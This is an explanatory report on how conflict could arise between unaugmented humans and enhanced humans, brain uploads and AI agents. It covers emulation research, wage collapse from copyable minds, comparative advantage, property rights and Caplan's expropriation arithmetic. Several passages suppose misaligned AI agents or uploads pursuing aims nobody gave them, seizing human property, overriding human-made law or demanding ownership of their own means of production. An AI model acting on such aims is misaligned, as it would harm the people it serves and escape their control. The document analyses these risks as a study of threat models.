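# How conflict could arise between unaugmented humans and enhanced, uploaded or artificial agents

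## The parties and what they could dispute

Throughout recorded history, disputes over property, law and government have been between biological humans of broadly similar ability, or the families, firms and states they form. Several technologies could change that. Genetic selection, drugs or brain implants might raise some people's abilities well beyond the ordinary range. Software copies of human brains might one day work, own property and make demands. AI systems already carry out long tasks with little supervision. This report covers how conflict could arise between such agents and unaugmented humans, and what would turn a disagreement into exclusion, expropriation or violence.

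An *unaugmented human* is a biological human without technology that raises their mental abilities well beyond the ordinary human range. Everyday aids such as coffee and smartphones do not count. An *enhanced human* has mental or physical abilities well beyond that range because of genetic intervention, drugs or implants. An *upload* is a working software copy of a particular human brain. The economist Robin Hanson, who has described in detail a possible economy of uploads, calls them "ems". An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps with some independence and is not a copy of a human brain.

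### How far each kind exists in December 2026

AI agents exist in large numbers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, though such groups were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders. Agents have since become an ordinary commercial product.

No one alive is an enhanced human in the sense above. The nearest hardware comes from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, whose device reads the brain activity behind intended movements and turns it into computer commands. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reported that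 more than 30 people had taken part in the company's work. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary muscles, so it aims to make up for an ability lost to illness. Neuralink's cursor-control record of 11.32 bits per second, which the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026) covered in October, already exceeds what most able-bodied people manage. But the record measures only how quickly a user can pick targets on a screen, not memory or reasoning.

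Embryo selection works more slowly. Parents going through IVF choose among their embryos partly by genetic scores, which some companies already sell. They usually have only a handful of embryos, all of which they could have had anyway, so selection shifts the odds within the ordinary range. Even a much stronger method that added gene editing would take about twenty years to produce an adult.

Uploads are further off. A true upload would be an emulation, which Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish from a simulation. Both match a brain's outputs, but an emulation does so by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. It can write in that person's style, but when a user asks about a childhood memory missing from the diary,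 it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or not. A chatbot that imitates a dead relative is therefore an AI system rather than an upload, however convincing it is.

Research on uploading has got about as far as the fruit fly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map to date, a wiring diagram of the male fly's brain and central nervous system that the company made with the Janelia research campus and others. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the map contains more than 166,000 neurons. That March, the startup Eon Systems posted a video of what it called an uploaded fly, a virtual insect that walks, cleans its head, turns toward a smell and eats.

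It is unclear how much of this behaviour comes from the measured brain. A wiring diagram records which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how strong the signals are or how they change with learning. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, a fly-brain model that a Berkeley group published in 2024 took only the layout and number of contacts from the map. It used the same firing thresholds and time constants for every neuron, because nobody can measure them cell by cell. When the researchers tested the model in living flies by activating the cells it had picked out, some predictions held and others failed.

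The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Researchers have imaged roughly one cubic millimetre of it at the resolution needed for a copy, a little under a millionth of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully checked neurons in that sample. In 2024, a team at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron between a fifth and a tenth of its real connections. Measurement may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. In a review covered by The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, a team led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick argues that any copy is limited by how completely scientists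 can measure the living brain.

The Asimov Press essay puts the first human emulation some decades away. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, on Cold Takes, suggests that forecasts based on neuroscience's own pace could be too slow, because advanced AI might speed up research in general, including brain science. In that case, capable AI agents would come first and lead to uploads. Either way, the AI case is the only one people have to deal with now, and arguments about uploads and enhanced humans depend on technology that may come late or never.

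### Copying, speed, backup, editing and cost

Human enhancement would make an old kind of inequality more severe. The problems raised by software minds would have less precedent, and most of them come from five properties of such minds.

AI systems and uploads could be copied, because an upload, like an AI system, would be a file. Once a developer has trained an AI system, a second instance costs only the hardware it runs on, and Hammond and colleagues point out that the expense of training can be spread over millions of instances. A population of AI systems or uploads could grow as fast as someone could buy computers for it, and population size matters in labour markets, elections and armies.

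The parties could also think at different speeds. An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through a subjective year in under nine hours. Thirty days' notice from a human court would be about 82 subjective years for the upload. Humans could hardly follow a negotiation at that pace, let alone supervise one.

An agent that can restart from last night's backup after being destroyed risks less in a fight than a human, who has only one body. The backup is also a weakness, because anyone who steals it can run a copy of the agent.

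Editing means changing a mind directly. Developers routinely retrain AI systems, with imperfect control over the result. People might be able to run an uploaded brain long before they know how to alter a loyalty or a fear without damaging the rest of the mind. Control over an upload's surroundings would come much sooner than editing, because the server's operator supplies everything the upload sees and hears. An operator with good editing tools might remove a mind's hostility or its reluctance to hurt people.

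Running cost determines the lowest wage at which a software mind can work and how many of them anyone can afford. AI agents are already cheap to run, but it is not yet clear whether uploads would be. Karnofsky guesses in Cold Takes that today's computers might be enough once scientists know which details of the brain to include. The Fudan run suggests it would be harder than that, since it used 14,000 processors for something much slower and cruder than a person. Any argument that starts from billions of cheap, fast uploads assumes that Karnofsky is right or that hardware will improve a great deal.

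| | Unaugmented human | Enhanced human | Upload | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | No; some twenty years to raise an adult | No; the same twenty years | Yes | Yes |
| Speed | Biological | Biological, perhaps with faster links to machines | Adjustable if the hardware allows | Already far above human speed on many tasks |
| Backup | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Editing | Slow and indirect | Genes before birth, drugs and implants after | Possible in principle | Routine but imprecise |
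| Running cost | Food, housing, care | The same, plus the enhancement | Unknown, probably high at first | Low |
| Starting motives | Human | Human | Those of the person copied | Whatever training produced |

The columns for unaugmented and enhanced humans are nearly the same. An enhanced elite might be brilliant and rich, but it would stay small for decades. Its members would still need sleep and hospitals, and the first of them would have unaugmented parents. Arguments that depend on explosive population growth or on restoring the dead from a file do not apply to this group.

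### Motives, alignment and moral status

An upload starts out thinking like the person copied. In Karnofsky's Cold Takes scenario, uploads write to their biological originals, marry, have children of a kind and work for human employers. These ties give them reasons to care what happens to unaugmented people, at least at first. He expects their experiences and thinking styles to diverge over time. Editing uploads, or making many copies of a few unusual individuals, could weaken the ties faster.

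An AI agent may not have any such ties. It learns from human writing and can pick up bad human dispositions as well as good ones. Hammond and colleagues suggest changing training data to reduce vengefulness and the habit of seeing every gain as someone else's loss. *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's goals match what humans want. A badly misaligned agent could become a party to conflict in its own right, with aims that nobody gave it. Good alignment would remove that danger, but conflict could still arise because humans want different things. If two rival firms or armies each have an agent that serves them faithfully, the agents will work against each other as instruments of the people on either side, who are the real parties to the conflict.

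A being has *moral status* if its interests count morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, but smashing a laptop wrongs at most its owner. Legal standing is separate. A company can own land and sue even though it has no feelings, while slave codes withheld legal personhood from people who clearly had moral status. A *digital mind* is an upload or AI system that is conscious or otherwise has interests of its own. There is no agreed test for whether a system is one.

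In Cold Takes, Karnofsky uses a thought experiment to make the case for conscious uploads. A person's neurons are replaced one at a time with electronic parts that send exactly the same signals, until only electronics remain. The person behaves as before throughout. If experience had faded along the way, he argues, the person would have noticed and might have remarked on it, yet identical signals rule out any change in what the person says. The inference from unchanged speech to unchanged experience is doubtful. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue can reply that the person would keep talking as before while their experience faded. The argument also lends little support to claims about consciousness in present AI agents, since they do not reproduce the signals of any brain.

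Conflict could arise before anyone settles whether uploads are conscious. Karnofsky observes that uploads without consciousness would still believe they were conscious, and they would press for what their originals valued.

### Why most conflicts of interest stay peaceful

Two parties have a *conflict of interest* when the best outcome for one is not the best for the other. A *dispute* begins when they press incompatible claims, such as when both demand the same land or one asserts a right that the other denies. *Violent conflict* is the use of physical force over such claims. Against software minds, this includes wiping their storage or cutting the power to their machines.

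Hammond and colleagues classify interactions between agents by how far the agents' goals overlap. In a common-interest setting, every agent ranks the outcomes identically. This is rare among humans (two teammates both want to win, but each may want to score the winning point), but a developer can give a thousand AI agents exactly the same goal. In a constant-sum setting, one side gains exactly what the other loses. Almost all settings of interest are *mixed-motive* and fall between these extremes. The parties want different things but can still gain by cooperating.

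They use "conflict" for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that some available alternative would have made at least one party better off and nobody worse off. This includes a war, a lawsuit that the two sides could have settled on the same terms without the lawyers' fees, and the ruin of a fishery by boats that never came near each other. In GovSim, a 2024 test they describe, language models had to share a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Models have improved so much since then that the number is a poor guide to current agents, but the result illustrates how much damage is possible without an attack.

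Violence is rarer than conflict in this broad sense because it destroys what the parties could have divided. Suppose that a town of unaugmented humans and a company of uploads both claim a power station worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and each would lose 15 by fighting, whoever won. Each side then expects 50 minus 15, or 35, from a fight, so any division that gives both more than 35 is better for both. When one side is much stronger, peace can still leave the weaker side badly off. If the uploads' chance of winning rises to 90%, they expect 75 from fighting and the town expects to lose 5. A peaceful deal is still better than a fight for both sides, but the town can no longer count on more than 25 and might get nothing.

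Hammond and colleagues name two major reasons deals fail: uncertainty about what the other side will do, and the inability to make promises that the other side can believe. Among humans, courts, markets and elections settle most disputes long before either problem leads to violence. New kinds of agent may lack access to those institutions, and the parties could dispute that access too.

### Resources, rights and authority

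Resources are the most obvious thing the parties could dispute. An upload continues to exist only while somebody runs it, and in the regulated future that Karnofsky imagines in Cold Takes, the law requires a prepaid server contract lasting at least 100 years from the birth of the person copied. If many such contracts expired during a winter power shortage, households would want the electricity for heating and the uploads would want it to go on living. The households' case would be harder to make if the uploads were super-beneficiaries, beings that gain far more well-being than a human from the same resources. The situation would still be mixed-motive, since both groups would gain from another power station.

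Rights concern what others may do to a party, and what that party may own, sign or refuse. Karnofsky considers, as a route to disaster, a rule that lets the owner of a server run anything on it, including copies of people whom the owner forces to work or uses in experiments. Under the opposite rule, uploads are legal persons from the start, so erasing a disk that holds one would count as killing someone, whereas the first rule would treat it as disposing of property. Enhanced humans would not face this problem, because they would already be citizens. Disputes with them would more likely be over special privileges, or over whether others could exclude them from jobs and competitions.

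The parties could dispute authority, the power to make and enforce rules. For example, a parliament elected by biological humans might cap the number of copies any upload may make, and uploads who outnumber the electorate might refuse to recognise the law. Karnofsky expects numbers and speed to make uploads the dominant political and military players, who would probably determine what the lives of biological humans were like. Whoever holds authority can also reopen any earlier settlement about electricity or property, so a party might accept a poor share of the resources but still refuse to give up its vote or veto.

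## Work, land and property when minds can be copied

A software mind that does a job well could change what humans earn from that job long before it asks for a vote or a day in court. Robin Hanson has worked out the consequences for uploads in the most detail. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumes that brain copies are cheap to make and run, and then applies standard economics to a competitive market with little regulation. His argument about work and property has five steps:

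1. An employer trains one upload for a job and copies it as many times as the job requires. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gives the example of one good lawyer who becomes a billion good lawyers.
2. Whenever a job pays more than a worker costs, somebody makes another worker. Competition therefore pushes the wage down to that cost.
3. The cost consists of hardware and power, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job.
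4. As computers get cheaper, the total falls below what a human needs to stay alive.
5. Humans can then no longer live on wages. They have to live on assets such as shares, land and patents, or on charity.

The second step can happen with scans of relatively few people. Hanson estimates that 1,000 scanned humans, and about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, would be enough to bring almost all wages to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

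An example with invented numbers illustrates how wages could fall below what a human needs to live. Suppose that a human needs $20,000 a year. Hardware and power for one upload at human speed cost $640,000 a year when the technology arrives, and the cost halves every year. Training costs $1 million, but 10,000 copies share it, so it adds only $100 per copy. For the first few years the human is the cheaper worker. The upload's running cost falls to $20,000 after five years and $5,000 after seven. Even if wages settle at four times the running cost, the top of Hanson's range, they reach $20,000 in year seven and $10,000 in year eight. A starting price ten times higher would delay this fall in wages by only a little over three years.

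Hanson assumes that the cost of running an upload is proportional to its speed. An upload at ten times human speed costs ten times as much and does ten times the work, so the cost per unit of work stays the same. Cutting out rest lowers that cost, because a copy that works for eight hours and then ends uses a third of the computer time of one that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen. He therefore expects short-lived copies to do most of the work.

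The second step is partly a prediction about politics, because a government could try to stop the fall in wages by limiting copies or setting a minimum wage. Hanson expects employers to evade such rules with hidden copies, and permissive places to soon outgrow strict ones. He grants that strong global coordination could prevent the outcome, though it would need a lot of surveillance.

Enhanced humans would not set off this process, because each one still takes twenty years to grow up.

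Hanson was wrong about which software minds would come first. In the io9 interview, he estimated that AI with human-level skill in most areas was two to four centuries away, based on the pace of progress that veteran researchers had described to him. The first three steps apply at least as well to AI agents as to uploads, since nobody has to scan a brain and agents don't need pay. The fourth and fifth are less certain. As Hanson points out in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), uploads are such close substitutes for humans that if they are much better at any job, they are probably better at nearly all of them. Machines that differ a lot from humans may leave many jobs for which humans are still the better choice.

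### How fast the supply of AI labour is growing

Chips limit how many copies of an agent can work at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has estimated how many agents all the AI chips sold so far could serve simultaneously. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that this number grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. At the faster rate, the potential AI workforce doubles about every five and a half months, whereas the human population grows by less than 1% a year.

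The figure describes what the hardware could do in theory. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index assumes a standard workload in which each agent draws on a long stored context and adds about 1,000 new tokens (word fragments) per request. When Epoch AI tested one leading Nvidia chip with a real model, measured throughput was about half the prediction. The 90% range for the growth rate is 4.2 to 5.1. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, partly because the last change of chip generation multiplied capacity per chip by eight and the next should multiply it by only about 2.2.

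Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected shipments of the memory chips that limit production and worked out how many agents the resulting hardware could run. Hardware built from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents, working nights and weekends, to supply the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, or about 8 billion with cheaper models. For comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers. Matching employees' hours is not enough to replace them, since the quality of agents' work varies. Li and Bye also warn that demand might not keep up, which would leave a glut of agents. A glut would hurt human wages by pushing the price of an agent's time down further.

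Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimate that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% every quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. At that pace, the $640,000 in the example above would fall below $20,000 in a year and a half instead of five years. However, the estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and developers sometimes tune models to do well on benchmarks. The decline also slows, from about 66% a quarter when a capability is new to 32% after two years. One of the price series tracks the cost of answering a single multiple-choice science question, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. A lawyer's or a nurse's job involves much more than answering such questions, so these prices probably overstate how quickly the cost of replacing a whole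 worker is falling.

### Comparative advantage

Hanson's argument seems to imply that a slower, costlier worker has nothing to sell. The usual reply is that a person who is worse than everyone else at everything can still have a *comparative advantage* in something. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task when the work they give up to do it is worth less than the work another producer would have to give up.

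The economics writer Noah Smith applies the idea to AI. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, imagines a unit of computing that could produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same hour. Suppose also that the human would produce only $20 as an engineer. With one unit of computing and one human hour available, the possibilities are:

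| Arrangement | AI produces | Human produces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as doctor, human as engineer | $1,000 | $20 | $1,020 |
| AI as engineer, human as doctor | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The second arrangement is far better even though the AI is five times as good a doctor, because each hour it spent in the clinic would mean losing $2,000 of engineering work. Smith concludes that humans could keep plentiful, well-paid jobs even if AI became better at all of them, provided that something limits AI but not humans. He thinks the most likely limit is computing power. He also expects a very rich society to pay generously for what humans still do, perhaps $300 for a haircut.

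Technologists often reply that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that as abundance makes people richer, they want more, so the most valuable uses of AI stay expensive and there will always be something better for the AI to do than the human's job.

But comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects to another optimist who relies on the same idea that humans could keep their comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's pay. In the clinic example, suppose computing becomes so plentiful that firms run out of $2,000 engineering tasks, and the best remaining use of an extra unit is worth $500. A clinic can then rent a unit for $500 and get $1,000 worth of care. An hour of human work supplies a fifth as much care, so no clinic will pay more than $100 for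 it. If the price of a unit falls to $10, the human gets at most $2. The human still has a comparative advantage in medicine and might still have a job, but could not live on the pay.

### Wages and the cost of computing

How far wages fall therefore depends on the long-run value of an extra unit of computing. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out this value for an economy with artificial general intelligence, which he defines as computers being able to do every kind of valuable work given enough computing power. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit.

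In his model each kind of work takes a certain amount of computing to replicate. Workers do best by specialising in the task that would take the most. Their wage then approaches

*W* = *A* × *C*

where *C* is the computing needed to replace an hour of that work and *A* is the output that one more unit of computing yields. In the clinic example, *C* is one fifth of a unit. Restrepo finds that *A* settles at a positive constant. Human work therefore never becomes worthless, since it always saves some computing, but the wage stops growing while the economy goes on expanding.

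This appears to violate comparative advantage, which seems to imply that AI and humans should specialise in different things. Restrepo separates *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy, without which growth eventually stalls, from *supplementary* work, such as crafts or hospitality, which can stay at a fixed level without holding the economy back. If only humans did some of the bottleneck work, its supply would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and at some point it would be worth using computers for that work too. He adds that the textbook theory never required both sides to specialise fully. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country can make both goods and set their relative price. Humans may remain the only ones doing supplementary work, but only because their wages for it are lower than the cost of the computing needed to automate it.

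Labour's share of total income then goes to zero. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and says all the world's computers might one day perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Eight billion humans would then account for less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the total. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply to Restrepo, cites an estimate of about 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second for all AI computing in 2025, which is under 1% of the combined capacity of human brains even at the low figure. If AI computing grew 2.6-fold every year, it would match that combined capacity in about seven years at the low figure and about fourteen at the high one. These comparisons are crude, since an AI system may need far more or far less computing than a brain for a given job.

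The reply's main point is that if essential physical tasks are expensive enough to automate, humans could go on doing them for a long time and keep a positive share of income. It draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that things humans find easy, such as walking and handling objects, take enormous amounts of computing, while mathematics and logic take relatively little. The cost of automating physical work would give workers some protection from AI agents, but less from uploads, which would already have a human's motor skills and would need only a suitable robot body.

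*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks human tasks by the computing they require and finds two similar possible outcomes. Wages can keep rising if there is no upper limit to the complexity of human tasks, because machines will always be unable to do some of them. If there is a limit, as the finite capacity of the brain suggests, wages collapse once machines reach it. Smith discusses this model and accepts that it implies a sudden partial collapse when machines become able to do the last task, because human labour stops being a scarce complement to machines and becomes a poor substitute for them.

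The speed of wage changes affects the risk of conflict. Restrepo finds that when a shortage of computing holds automation back, wages change smoothly and workers have time to shift to other tasks. When computing is plentiful but people don't yet know how to automate a job, a breakthrough can suddenly cut pay across a whole occupation while workers in others still earn a premium. People who lose income this way have an obvious grievance, and the owners of computing hold most of what those people might demand.

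### Land and energy

Hanson describes wages falling below what a human needs, while Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AI. Both can be right because they make different assumptions about land and energy.

Restrepo's proof imagines a tenth of all workers moving to a zone without AI, where they could produce as much as they did before AI. If this were more than they earned outside, the move would raise total output. But in a competitive market with no waste, no such move can raise output, so they must already earn at least that much. The argument works as long as labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would also need fields, houses and fuel, and they would have to bid for them against AI firms. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the sum of wages and returns to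 land would rise in any case. A farmer who owns the farm would benefit from that rise, but a tenant's rent could go up without any increase in wages.

Smith makes a similar exception to his own argument. Comparative advantage protects humans if the limit on computing is something humans do not need. Energy does not qualify, because humans need it too. If anyone can get more computing by adding energy, Smith writes, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to get more AI. Suppose a household uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year at 30 cents each, and a data centre can turn a kilowatt-hour into $2 worth of output. Data centres will outbid the household at any price below $2, so its bill rises from $3,000 to about $20,000 without any violence or lawbreaking.

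Smith's main precedent is working horses. They kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but the land for their stables and the labor of looking after them became worth more in other uses. He also gives two human cases. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leaves nearby households short, and growing cash crops probably worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions.

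He doubts that it would come to this. Governments would probably tax the owners of AI or limit its use of resources before letting people starve. Chips are also hard to make for reasons unrelated to energy. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, while energy prices have changed little. But when he reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he presented it as a case for legal limits on the land and energy that data centres may take. Whether humans will keep good jobs, and not just whether they could, therefore depends on governments still answering to humans.

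Hanson thinks owners would do very well. In his scenario, uploads crowd into a few hot, dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. His working estimate is that the upload economy doubles every month, so a $1,000 investment that kept pace would be worth about $4 million after a year. His Overcoming Bias post *Seek Peace, Not Values* argues that modest savings today could support many descendants if property rights are secure later. He concedes that richer parties might outbid them for things in fixed supply, such as houses with a sea view.

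The economist Bryan Caplan finds monthly doubling the hardest part of the scenario to believe. In a June 2016 critique on Econlib, he argues that zoning, scarce natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would prevent it. At ordinary rates of return, people would need much more savings to live on. A person who needs $20,000 a year and earns 5% must own $400,000, and a great many people own almost nothing. Hanson tells MIT IDE that everyone should get assets or insurance before uploads arrive, since the change could take as little as five years once it starts. Without such preparation, the first serious dispute over property might be between humans with capital and humans without it.

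### Whether property law would protect human owners

Hanson describes humans in the upload economy as marginal. Caplan objects that if humans own most of that economy, they are no more marginal than a car company's shareholders, who never assemble a car. But shareholders depend on courts to enforce their claims. Humans in this scenario would be a small, slow and rich minority who do no necessary work, and they would keep their wealth only as long as the uploads respected their property rights.

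Hanson bases his hope on an analogy with retirement. Workers today do not kill pensioners and take their savings, even though pensioners produce little. This is partly because doing so would endanger the legal, financial and political order that workers also rely on, and partly because workers have retired parents and friends. Hanson argues that uploads might hold back for the same reasons if they use the same institutions as humans, or closely connected ones, and keep many direct social ties with humans.

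The analogy is better than it first appears because uploads expect to retire, even though they don't expect to become human. Hanson thinks that a mind becomes inflexible after one to a few subjective centuries of work, and that uploads would then move to cheap, slow hardware and live on their savings. A retired upload would be idle, slow and dependent on old property claims, much like a human owner. If working uploads let the courts take assets from slow, idle owners, they would set a precedent that could be used against them once they retired.

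Hanson had already defended the general principle in "Prefer Law to Values", an Overcoming Bias post about what sort of robots people should want. He compares the question to choosing a foreign country to retire to. A sensible person would look for low prices, some friends and safety from theft, and would not much care how the locals answer surveys about their values. Likewise, he argues, humans should care less about whether robots share their values than about whether both sides live under a law they can accept. He especially wants robots to use the same law among themselves as with humans, because they would then have their own reasons to keep it working.

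Speed makes that condition hard to meet. A typical upload in Hanson's scenario runs a thousand times faster than a human. Human courts would be too slow for uploads, who would set up their own. Hanson predicts that upload law would change greatly, with investigators who are temporary copies and betting markets on the outcomes of cases. Once most business between uploads went through separate courts, uploads could damage the human courts without much harm to themselves. Shared finance would probably hold up better, because humans and uploads would own shares in the same companies.

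Social ties face the same difficulty. For an upload at that speed, a one-minute chat with a human lasts nearly 17 hours. The upload could make a slow copy of itself for the conversation, which would cost very little, but it would have to care enough to do so.

Uploads might protect the property of all slow owners, or they might protect slow uploads and exclude biological humans. Hanson's argument works only if the second rule is hard to adopt or to trust. Uploads could also seize property by legal means. Hanson notes that newcomers in a democracy could vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper, and a steep tax on idle land could have much the same effect as confiscation.

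AI agents have fewer reasons to hold back than uploads. They have no former lives among humans and no old age to save for, and an agent that cannot own property has nothing for the courts to protect. For now, this lack of property rights also means that human owners collect the income from the agents' work. Smith worries that AI might successfully demand ownership of its own means of production.

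### Caplan's arithmetic

Even if Hanson is right about the uploads' incentives, a small risk in each generation becomes a large one over many generations. Caplan observes that uploads would live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of them had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

The cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the risk per generation and *n* is the number of generations. With *p* at 0.5%, it takes 100 generations in a year to reach 39%. At a thousand times human speed, a calendar year contains 1,000 subjective years, so each generation would have to last only ten subjective years. A more typical 25-year generation gives 40 generations and a risk of 18%. The year would contain even fewer generations if each lasted a full working career as Hanson describes it.

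| Length of a generation (subjective years) | Generations per human year | Risk in one human year | Risk in two human years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | 3.3 | 2% | 3% |

Caplan could recover his 40% with 25-year generations by raising the risk per generation to about 1.3%, or by running the uploads two and a half times faster. Neither number would be absurd. But he gave 0.5% as an illustration, without evidence, so the yearly figure is also unsupported. The arithmetic still shows that a level of safety humans would accept over one of their own generations could be far too low at upload speed.

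The formula also assumes that the risk is constant. Caplan thinks it would rise. In a summary on Econlib, he argues that within a few of their own generations the uploads would develop a separate identity and social network, which are preconditions for violence between groups. If the risk starts at 0.5% and grows by 2% of its value each generation, the total risk over 40 generations is about 26% instead of 18%. The risk could also fall as institutions prove reliable and both sides get used to the arrangement. If it shrank by a tenth each generation, the total risk would never exceed about 5%.

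Caplan's formula assumes that the risk of collapse in each generation is independent of what happened in earlier ones. This is a stronger assumption than it looks, because each peaceful generation is evidence that the shared legal order is solid. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the order is completely solid and a 10% chance that it is fragile, in which case it has a 5% risk of collapse in each generation. The average risk in the first generation is still 0.5%, but the total risk is about 9% after 40 generations and can never exceed 10%, the chance that the order was fragile to begin with.

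Some risks do not speed up with the uploads. Power shortages, the building of robots and the movement of physical forces would happen at closer to normal speed, while grievances, elections and changes of fashion among uploads would happen at the uploads' own speed. Uploads might rewrite a share register in a few hours, but they would need machines on the ground to take over a power station or a farm.

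Caplan's doubts about growth also weaken his estimate. Hanson chose a speed of about a thousand times human speed so that an upload's career would fit within one doubling of the economy. If the economy doubled once a year instead of once a month, the same reasoning would give a speed of about 83 times human speed. Each human year would then contain about eight ten-year generations, and the yearly risk would be about 4%. The total risk over the upload era would stay about the same, since a slower economy would make the era longer, but humans would have years to notice trouble and respond.

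Hanson did not dispute the calculation. He replied on Econlib that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he meant to. He wrote that a reasonable hope is different from telling people not to worry, and that he could offer few guarantees. He expects the upload era to last only a year or two, and says he can predict little about what would follow. Caplan answered that his own argument made it likely that humans would be wiped out one year in, and asked Hanson to say where it went wrong. "Likely" is too strong even on Caplan's own figures, which do not pass 50% until about 139 generations. But Hanson concedes a lot in his defence, because a retirement plan that might last for two years is of little use to a human who expects to live for another fifty.

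Caplan does not think this would happen if uploads were ever built. He expects employers to copy humble, uncomplaining workaholics, who he thinks would pose no serious threat and would leave humans in charge of politics and business. Hanson's forecast partly supports this, since he expects uploads to be unusually conscientious and agreeable. But he also expects them to be about as elite as today's billionaires and heads of state, who rarely leave other people in charge. Selecting for docility would protect human owners only while humans did the selecting. Once uploads ran the firms that choose whom to copy, they could select for loyalty to themselves.

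## Digital minds that gain more from the same resources

Hanson and Caplan disagree about whether uploads would take human property. A separate question is whether uploads or conscious AI systems could have a good moral claim to it. One argument for such a claim grew out of an objection to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, which gains far more well-being from other people's sacrifices than they lose by making them. Total utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to give up everything for the monster, which Nozick found unacceptable.

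Derek Parfit, another philosopher, thought it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life. But he pointed out that a large enough population, which is easy to imagine, could take the monster's place. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that software could make both the monster and the population real. They consider "utility monster" an insulting name for a being with great needs or an extraordinarily good life, so they use "super-beneficiary" instead. Their main argument assumes only that such a being benefits more than a human from what it receives, not that it has higher moral status.

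### Routes to a super-beneficiary

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could get more well-being than humans from the same resources. The simplest is that they could be cheap to run, since they need no food, housing or medicine. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that supports one human for a month could instead support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that they offer little evidence for such low costs beyond the falling price of hardware. The Fudan brain model suggests that early uploads, at least, would be expensive.

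The combined strength of digital minds' claims to resources would also grow as they were copied. Copying makes minds easy to replace, too. An operator could delete an outdated mind and run the newest version on the same hardware, so a great many minds might die young although they could have lived for centuries. Anyone who thinks it unfair for some to die young while others live long would have a reason to spend resources on keeping these minds running.

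Shulman and Bostrom also expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. If the cost rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes, a fast mind gets no more subjective time per dollar than a slow one. But a rich upload could still buy a thousand years of experience per calendar year, whereas even a billionaire human gets only one.

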